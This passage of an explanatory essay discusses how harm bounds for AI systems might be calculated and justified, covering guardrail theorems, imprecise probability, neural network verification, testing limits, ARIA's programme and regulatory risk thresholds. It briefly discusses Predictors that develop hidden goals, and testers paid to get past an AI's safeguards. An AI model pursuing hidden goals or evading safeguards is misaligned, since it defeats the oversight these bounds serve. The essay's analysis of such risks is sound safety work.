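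The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training never rewards harm, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous predictors over others in the same band. Training could still favour them by accident. For example, a predictor that has learned to model scheming people might be more prone to coordinated errors than a random one with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether anything that affects training, such as the size of its updates, also predicts danger within a band.

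The limit depends on the product of *C*_bad and *R*_shell, so neither a modest *C*_bad nor a tiny *R*_shell is enough on its own. If *R*_shell were 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ but *C*_bad were 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, the theorem would allow a probability of 100%. Such a large factor is conceivable, because ordinary training also produces networks that random chance would practically never produce.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result does not cover imperfect predictors earlier in training. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, which is not obvious, because small increases in risk from many individually acceptable answers can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm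 by 0.01 and these increases added together, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times higher.

### Safe according to the posterior

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of training a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but adds that the case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem gives no figure, so "extremely small" depends on the informal arguments about the two quantities.

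The theorem covers only one source of danger, a Predictor that develops hidden goals or behaves as if it had them. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or several Predictors that interact. It also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice, which may be false when a doctor needs an answer urgently.

The theorem also doesn't cover larger systems that use the Predictor to choose actions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* made a similar point about LawZero's earlier plans, arguing that no theorem about training can prevent someone from adding such a system later.

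The most important limit is that the definition of "dangerous" takes the probability of harm from the posterior, not from the true world. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of leading to an epidemic, but the data contain nothing about the mechanism, so the posterior puts the chance at one in a million. A Predictor that outputs one in a million is honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The guardrail might well release the answer, and the Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

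The 2024 limits apply to the true probability of harm if the true theory has nonzero prior probability and the guardrail has the exact posterior. The 2026 theorem does not require an exact posterior, but it covers only the posterior's estimate of harm. In the epidemic example, further training on the same data would not help, because it would only bring the Predictor's estimate closer to "one in a million".

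## What if no single probability can be justified?

In the epidemic example, the data contained nothing about the mechanism, yet the posterior still gave a precise figure, one in a million. Someone with so little evidence might prefer to say they don't know the probability. The theory of imprecise probability allows this by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of them. The harm bound is then the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set.

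### Credal sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One is fair, and about half of its first hundred tosses have landed heads. The other may be biased, and nobody has seen it tossed. A single probability of heads would be 50% for both coins, although for the second it would reflect only a lack of evidence favouring either side. An imprecise model can give 50% for the first coin and a range from 0% to 100% for the second.

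The set of distributions is called a credal set. The lowest probability that any member gives to an event is the event's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. If the lower probability of "no harm" is 96%, the upper probability of harm is 4%. The definition also requires the set to contain its boundary and every weighted average of its members, but adding these never changes the worst case.

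Credal sets can also explain a common preference about bets. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture. Most people will pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black must together be worth $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50. With a credal set in which the chance of red ranges from 40% to 60%, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn.

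### A decision in two steps

Suppose the robot arm carries a pan of hot oil past a bystander in two moves, and a fault in either move causes harm. The engineers know only that each move has a fault probability between 0.001 and 0.02, whatever happened in the move before.

Harm is most likely if both probabilities are 0.02. The chance of two moves without a fault is then 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604, so the upper probability of harm is 3.96%. Using only the middle of the range, 0.0105, would give a risk of 1 − 0.9895², or 2.09%, which is about half the upper probability.

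The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the arm could make its second move slowly, with a fault probability known from long experience to be 0.015.

| Second move | Lowest risk of harm | Risk using the average | Highest risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20% | 2.09% | 3.96% |
| Slow | 1.60% | 2.53% | 3.47% |

An engineer who uses the average will choose the fast move, while one who wants the lowest upper limit will choose the slow one. If the true fault probability is 0.001, the slow move is eight times as likely to cause harm as the fast one, even though it has the better guarantee.

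If harm required a fault in both moves, the words "whatever happened in the move before" would also lower the upper probability from 2% to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Without those words, the faults could share a cause, like those of the limiter and the brake. An engineer who doesn't know how two events are connected can still use the smaller of their probabilities as an upper limit on the probability of both happening.

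### Intervals in verification

A Markov decision process is a model in which a controller chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probability of each possible next state. In an interval Markov decision process, each of these probabilities has a lower and an upper limit. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) treats such a model as a set of ordinary ones that differ only in their transition probabilities. The verifier searches for the policy that does best in the worst case.

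It can do this by working backwards. Before the arm's second move, the worst-case risk is 0.02 for the fast move and 0.015 for the slow one, so the controller should choose the slow one. Before the first move, the worst-case risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.015, or 3.47%, as in the table. Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every state until the answers converge. PRISM, the program Ayub and Hasan used for the surgical robot, can perform it. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that the worst case is quick to find even when an action has many possible next states.

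These models are useful because data may support limits on a probability when its exact value is hard to obtain, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out. For example, 149 trials without a fault support an upper limit of 0.02 on the fault probability at 95% confidence. The limit could still be wrong, because an arm with a slightly higher fault probability would pass all 149 trials almost 5% of the time. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives guarantees for models learned from samples in this way.

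The same work shows that verification becomes harder when an interval includes zero. Suppose a jammed brake has a 0.1% to 10% chance of freeing itself each second. Even in the worst case, it will eventually free itself. But if the lower limit is zero, it may stay jammed forever, so the verifier has to treat the problem more like a game against an opponent who decides which events are possible.

For human behaviour, even an interval may be hard to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They would therefore give the verifier a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, as for the passer-by who might bump the bench. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the bystander stands still, 1% if they walk past and 30% if they grab the pan. The upper probability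 of harm is 30%, even if people rarely grab pans, because the model doesn't include how likely each behaviour is.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses fixed probabilities for a household robot's movements and the objects it handles, and sets of probabilities for the people around it. People may react to what the robot did earlier, so the worst case has to allow for their behaviour changing over time.

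### Hypotheses that leave things out

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses such sets. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said it is meant for cases where none of a learner's hypotheses describes the real world. The harm limits in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper depend on the assumption that one of the theories is true. An AI in the physical world can hardly have a complete theory of the world that is true, because the world contains the AI and is far more complex than it.

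An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world and allows anything consistent with that part. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day, and residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total number of trips but not how they divide between the two destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A hypothesis is true if the real traffic stays within what it allows, so the algorithm doesn't need to model the weather.

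The algorithm learns the total from experience and judges each setting of the lights by the worst possible division of trips. Its regret is the difference between its total score and the score that someone who knew the true hypothesis could have guaranteed. Kosoy proved that regret over *N* days grows roughly in proportion to √*N*.

That result did not include a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found one for a special case, with regret that grows at most as √*T* over *T* rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Their theorem has these conditions:

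- At least one partial hypothesis is true.
- The reward is a known linear function of the action and the outcome.
- The possible actions form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), and so do the possible outcomes.
- Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome. A technical condition excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes.

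If the regret were exactly √*T*, it would be 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points after a million, so the average regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 points. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so they have no fast algorithm unless P = NP.

This guarantee limits the total loss, but it is not a harm bound, because a learner can meet it and still make serious mistakes in individual rounds. Kosoy and Pathak also present a simpler learner that starts with a narrow guess about what each action can lead to and widens the guess when results fall outside it. Early on, it is therefore too optimistic about the worst case. That is a good way to explore, but a guardrail would need to start with a wide guess and narrow it.

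### A first experiment

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two options, which paid off 70% and 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while ordinary Bayesian agents started with a specific probability.

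| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret. The test was also much easier for the agent because its two kinds of world included the true one. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which earlier choices don't change the situation.

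### When the bound says nothing

A wide set of probabilities can make the upper probability useless. If the arm makes 100 fast moves and any fault causes harm, the risk is between 9.5% and 86.7%. After 200 moves, the upper probability is 98%. This upper limit is correct, but it would be nearly the same for a very dangerous machine.

More data may not narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose the engineer's prior probability that the arm's gears are worn is the whole range from 0% to 100%. That range includes a prior of exactly 100%, which no number of clean runs can lower. The posterior range is therefore still 0% to 100%, and the upper probability of an escape on the next run stays at 1 in 100.

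Walley accepted this as the consequence of starting with complete ignorance, and pointed out that a slightly narrower prior can give reasonable results. If the prior for worn gears runs from 1% to 50%, 100 clean runs narrow the range to between 0.4% and 27%. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper end falls to about 0.005%. Another proposal is to drop members of the set that gave the observed data an extremely low probability. This would let even the completely ignorant engineer learn, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

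### When learning makes the bound worse

New information can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose 1% of brakes are defective. Each has a lamp that indicates its condition, but nobody knows whether a lit lamp means "defective" or "sound". The credal set includes every probability from 10% to 90% that lit means defective. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the risk of a defect is 1% under every member of the set. Once someone looks, the upper probability rises to 8.3%, whether the lamp is lit or dark.

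A guardrail with a 5% threshold would let the arm run before anyone looked at the lamp and stop it once someone had looked, whatever the lamp showed. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle about a painted coin to argue that imprecise probabilities are a poor model of rational belief. Dilation is also a problem for I. J. Good's theorem that, roughly, free information is worth having.

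One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that every probability function in the set is updated correctly. The lamp is irrelevant only if its two possible meanings are equally likely. Functions that don't treat them as equally likely should give a new estimate after the lamp is seen, higher for some and lower for others. The two outcomes also leave the engineers with different knowledge, even though the ranges match. Once they have seen the lamp, they can learn for certain whether the brake is defective by finding out how the lamp is wired. This is a good defence of the theory, but an engineer who uses only the upper probability still has a reason to avoid looking at the lamp.

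A worst-case rule can also go wrong when it judges decisions one at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga considers two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. In the worst case, each bet loses $10 on average, so an agent following the rule refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. The agent would avoid this mistake by judging the two bets as a single plan, but a guardrail that checks each action separately could make it.

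### Who chooses the set?

An engineer who can't justify 0.0105 may find it just as hard to justify a limit of exactly 0.02. One could replace that limit with a set of possible limits, then put another set around those, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people should go only as far as the problem requires, much as someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon. The philosopher Jon Williamson would stop earlier, at a single probability. Lecture notes from the Belief Functions and Applications Society (2025) say that eliciting a credal set from an expert may be difficult, and mention probability intervals as one way to make it easier.

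Whatever the method, the bound is valid only if the true distribution lies in the set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) includes this assumption in its account of credal sets. Using a range instead of an exact probability makes the assumption weaker. "Between 0.001 and 0.02" is true if the exact figure is anywhere in that range, so people who disagree about the figure can accept the same bound without saying how likely each value is.

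But the bound now depends entirely on the set's upper limit. Raising that limit from 0.02 to 0.03 raises the arm's upper probability of harm from 3.96% to 5.91%, while changing the lower limit has no effect. Imprecision reduces dependence on the model, but it still requires choosing a limit instead of a distribution. A limit is usually easier to defend because it requires only one claim, that nothing worse will happen.

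A limit on the total fault rate can cover even causes that nobody has thought of. The engineer who compared sound gears with worn ones could not account for a loose mounting bolt. A 2% limit on faults of every kind includes those caused by the bolt, and it holds as long as they don't push the total rate above 2%. Trials without faults support that limit only for the conditions in which the engineers ran them, so the limit may not hold if the bolt comes loose later.

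## Which harm bounds have been calculated for working systems?

Calculating a harm bound requires a verifier, a world model and figures to put into the model. Researchers have had all three for small neural networks that steer simulated machines, and some of their bounds are as low as 1 in a million. For larger systems, the published figures are mostly expert estimates or statistics from use. No one seems to have calculated an upper limit on the probability that a general-purpose AI in public use will cause serious harm.

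### Small networks in simulated machines

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its advice table, which took up too much memory. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, from "no turn needed" to a strong turn left or right. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

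Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, calculate how often a neural network breaks a rule when its inputs follow a given distribution. Their algorithm starts with the whole range of inputs and calculates limits on the network's outputs. If the limits show that every input in the range obeys the rule, or that every input breaks it, the range needs no further splitting. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

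Suppose the inputs known so far to break the rule account for 0.5% of the probability, and the unsettled ranges account for another 1.5%. The chance of a violation is then between 0.5% and 2%. Engineers can stop the calculation at any time and the upper limit will be sound, which puts the method at level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers. On several standard problems, the method took tens of seconds, while earlier methods took tens of minutes.

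The result depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. If the calculation treats all encounters between aircraft as equally likely, but real ones are concentrated where the network errs more often, the true rate of bad advice will be higher than the calculated one. The calculation also counts a single piece of bad advice as the harm, though it may not lead to a collision.

To bound the risk of a whole journey, the verifier has to follow the machine as it moves. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025) do this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. They train a second network, called a certificate, that assigns a positive number to every state of the machine. For a bound of 1 in a million, this number has to meet three conditions:

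- It is at most 1 wherever the machine can start.
- It is at least 1,000,000 wherever the machine is in danger.
- Until the machine reaches its target or danger, the number falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step.

A positive number can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the machine must eventually reach either its target or danger. The share-price argument behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail limits the chance that it reaches danger. A positive number that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in a million chance of ever reaching 1,000,000, however many steps the machine takes.

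The verifier must confirm the third condition in infinitely many states. It checks a grid of states and uses a limit on how steeply the certificate can change to cover the states in between. A certificate that rises from 1 to 1,000,000 is so steep that it needs an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore have the network produce the logarithm of the certificate's value, which rises only from 0 to about 14. They could then consistently verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

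This kind of work uses simulated machines, such as a pendulum that the network must balance upright. The bound is guaranteed only if the equations of motion and the distribution of random disturbances are exactly right. Any uncertainty about them has to be accounted for before the bound applies to a real pendulum.

The networks are also small. A typical size for these problems is two inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and one output, which gives 17,025 adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about ten million times as many.

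### When the network is too complex to analyse

Networks that interpret camera images are much harder to verify in this way, partly because someone would also have to describe the camera and everything it might see. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in its study of an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways, using a network to estimate the aircraft's position from images.

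They replaced the camera and the network with a table. For each true position, the table gives the probability of each answer the network might return, measured on a representative set of images. A program can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, as PRISM did for the surgical robot. The calculation uses only the network's error rates, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

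Those error rates come from testing, however, so the result is only as good as the test images. The rates in the table also don't depend on earlier errors. Suppose the network misreads the position in 1 image in 100, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, any three consecutive images have a 1 in a million chance of causing this. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because glare from a wet surface spoils all three images, the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

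### Risk models for misuse

Researchers have also tried to quantify the harm people might do with general-purpose AI. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

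For example, suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million. Since nobody knows these inputs exactly, Barrett and colleagues draw each from a range many thousands of times and report the spread of the results.

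The measured inputs to these risk models are AI systems' scores on two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, judged how those scores translate into a real attacker's chance of success. The human experts revised their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. The risk models help to show which step of an attack AI makes easier, but their results are ranges of estimates, and the top of a range is an upper limit only if the experts' own ranges were wide enough.

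The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming an AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards.

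All three figures are opinions. Only the AI's test score could be measured. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing in April 2025 indicated that a model already had. This error doesn't make their risk estimates wrong, since predicting epidemics is a different task, but it shows how far off a group of specialists can be on a question that can be checked.

A median is also a poor harm bound, because half the experts gave a higher figure. To get an upper limit, one could treat the experts' answers as a credal set and use the highest, but a single very pessimistic expert would then determine the result.

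Developers can measure a little more when they study their own safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays skilled testers to get past an AI's safeguards and records how much effort it takes. The developer then uses this measurement in a model of how many would-be attackers would give up, which also requires assumptions about people who have every reason to stay hidden. Because the developer is hypothetical, its figures are not a bound on harm from any real product.

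### How many clean trials would be enough?

Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure probability without any model of how the system works. Suppose the system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, this gives *np* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

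The table shows what the rule requires if each trial lasts an hour and 10,000 copies of the system run day and night.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 34 years |

Running the trials in the last row on a single copy would take about 342,000 years. One failure would raise the number of trials needed from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers fixed the fault, they would strictly have to start again, because the repaired system is a different one.

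In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for aircraft and other systems that lives depend on. They also considered two ways to shorten the testing. One is to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls while engineers find and fix bugs, then extend the curve. They showed that this still takes far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low.

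One approach to life-critical software is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. The gain depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli found that no feasible experiment could establish this at the very low failure rates required. They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs.

Public use of an AI does not easily overcome this limit. A chatbot that had a billion conversations a day would have three billion in three days, but somebody would have to recognise any harm in each conversation, including harm that appears months later. The conversations would also have to resemble future ones. ARIA raised this problem in the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme. Even if a fixed set of test questions reveals no problem, users may find one by wording their questions differently. They may also build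 the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, and there are far too many such programs to test.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the longest test records of any AI system that operates in the physical world. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Injury crashes are common enough to count, so this figure doesn't depend on assumptions about how the software works.

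On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

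This is consistent with the 82% figure, which is an average over the roads and conditions in which the cars drove, so a rare situation has almost no effect on it. Suppose a car meets a closure like this one once in a million miles. The fleet would then have met only 270 in 270 million miles. Even if the cars had handled all of them correctly, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure rate per closure.

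A separate safety mechanism could in principle keep the cars out of closed roads. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler "guards" that engineers can understand almost completely. They acknowledge that this is difficult for self-driving cars because a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A rule against entering a closed road is simple to write, but the guard has to recognise from cones, signs and parked patrol cars that the road is closed. If it misreads the scene in the same way as the driving software, it won't stop the car.

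### ARIA's plan for a working demonstration

ARIA set out to produce a calculated harm bound for an AI that controls something valuable, which neither tests nor expert estimates could provide. The idea came from *Mathematics for Safe AI*, in which Dalrymple (2023) suggested that scientific world models combined with mathematical proofs might make it possible to use powerful AI without harm. The first version of the thesis for ARIA's programme, with Dalrymple as director, followed in February 2024.

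In place of test questions, ARIA wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. For each one, the probability of an unsafe course of events would have to stay below a set limit. The programme would support this with three kinds of work:

- One group of teams would build a language for world models and specifications, along with a program to check proofs.
- A machine-learning team would train a controller for a complex system, at first in simulation, with a verified limit on its risk and better performance than controllers without one.
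- Other teams would bring such a controller into real use, for example to balance an electricity grid or manage clinical trials.

ARIA looked for at least one narrow field where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds. It preferred problems that scientists already understood and could in principle predict, and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts. This was a sensible way to begin, but it avoided the hardest part of building a world model. Success on the electricity grid would have been little evidence of how well the technology works for AI that deals with human behaviour or unknown biology.

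At first the programme sought only sound upper bounds from the machine-learning work. ARIA soon consulted experts and agreed to accept estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided the method also searched for worst cases. This lowered the minimum on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers from level 9 to level 7.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its search for the machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that he had come to think he would probably turn down every applicant. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the search immediately. The chief executive agreed, and the money went to the verification tools.

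ARIA later cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems as well. That work was meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than an open chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, so the demonstration would have reduced the danger less than planned. It let first-round projects finish. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA's description of the project does not mention a calculated level of risk.

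Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps quantitative guarantees as a goal and still lists power grids and medical devices among later applications, but ARIA now begins with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In August 2026, ARIA moved the research area containing the programme into a broader one called *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, without changing any active funding.

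The May 2026 thesis reports no calculated harm bound for a working system. This is weak evidence about whether such bounds are possible, because ARIA cancelled the main demonstrations before any team could attempt them. Its stated reasons concerned the speed of AI progress and the chances of international agreement, not a failed calculation. Still, the change suggests that even a sympathetic funder expected results sooner from software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He favoured information technology partly because it gives faster feedback. A firewall is also easier to specify, because the specification covers which messages get through and doesn't need a model of the water system behind it.

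### The turn to verified software

Verified software had already withstood attacks before AI could write proofs. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, skilled attackers made sustained attempts to break into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 resisted them. ARIA notes that the effort needed for such proofs used to scale badly with the size of the system.

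AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. The work also uncovered bugs that nobody had noticed for years. The proofs are absolute guarantees about code, of the kind Yudkowsky hoped for in 2005, and they do not include an estimate of the probability of harm.

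ARIA's 2026 call for proposals offered funding for more work like this, both to teams that build and verify security-critical components and to teams that attack the results. One funded project, Keystone, involves Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland and is described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). It aims to verify the software that runs large language models. A language model is a mathematical function from text to probabilities for the next token. Computing it directly would be too slow for a real service, so services take shortcuts, such as storing the results for an opening that many requests share. The Keystone team wants a machine-checked proof that a service with these shortcuts still computes the same function.

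Such a proof would rule out, for example, a bug that mixed up two users' requests. It would not bound the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer, because a correct service returns whatever the function gives. A harm bound would require specifying which answers are dangerous and modeling what people do with them.

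## How much risk is acceptable, and who has to say so?

A harm bound, unlike a proof that the harm cannot happen, requires someone to decide how much risk to accept. An engineer may show that a machine fails on at most 1 in 10,000 uses, but the calculation can't determine whether that is low enough. That rate would be excellent for a dishwasher if failure means leaving a plate dirty. But airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, there would be about ten crashes a day.

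Under the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI, society decides how much risk is acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once developers must provide quantitative assessments, society can demand a particular level of safety. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. If a government had demanded that rate in 1870, probably no bridges would have been built, so engineers must also be able to meet whatever limit is set.

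Aviation and nuclear power have had numerical risk limits for decades. As of the end of 2026, the main AI companies' safety frameworks and the main laws on advanced AI still specify no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Where other industries got their numbers

A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer or a society has decided to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" for a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

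Aviation regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure partly from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million flight-hours for all systems together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The figure was therefore based on a risk that passengers were already taking. There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, and many of the people at risk would never have chosen to use it.

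In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. If accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 people a year, the plant may add a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

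Between those two British limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose each of 200,000 residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident at the plant, or two deaths a year on average. A measure that halves the risk would save an average of one life a year. If the government values saving a life at £2 million, the operator should certainly pay £3 million a year for the measure, but probably not £100 million.

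ALARP could be very demanding for AI. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. If preventing each death is valued at £2 million, removing that risk would be worth £16 billion a year, and ALARP could require spending even more.

Limits on the risk to one person don't distinguish a hundred accidents that each kill one person from a single accident that kills a hundred. Regulators therefore plot how often accidents kill at least *N* people, for every *N*, and draw a line that the curve should stay below. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a societal risk curve. A Dutch guideline for sites with dangerous chemicals puts the line at 0.001/*N*² per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published a single point, saying that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at any one site.

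| Deaths, at least | Dutch guideline | Line through the British point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 50 | once in 2.5 million years | once in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in a billion years | once in 100,000 years |
| 8 billion | once in 6 × 10²² years | once in 800 billion years |

The last column assumes that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which keeps the expected deaths constant. Under the Dutch formula it must be a hundred times as rare. The two regulators' figures are not quite equivalent, because the British one marks where a risk becomes intolerable, and ALARP still applies below it. Neither regulator had human extinction in mind, but the last row shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the slope of the line, which reflects a judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones.

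### One catastrophe in a million years

Suppose a government decides to tolerate one AI catastrophe in a million years, and AI systems take a billion actions a year. The permitted risk per action is then:

(1/1,000,000) ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion

This division doesn't require the actions to be independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of a billion actions has a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, the total risk is at most one in a million.

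Nobody could confirm a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per action by counting catastrophes. Under the rule of three, that would take 3 × 10¹⁵ actions without a catastrophe, or three million years at a billion actions a year. Developers would have to calculate the risk from a model instead, and their uncertainty about a calculation that covers every action would be far larger than 10⁻¹⁵.

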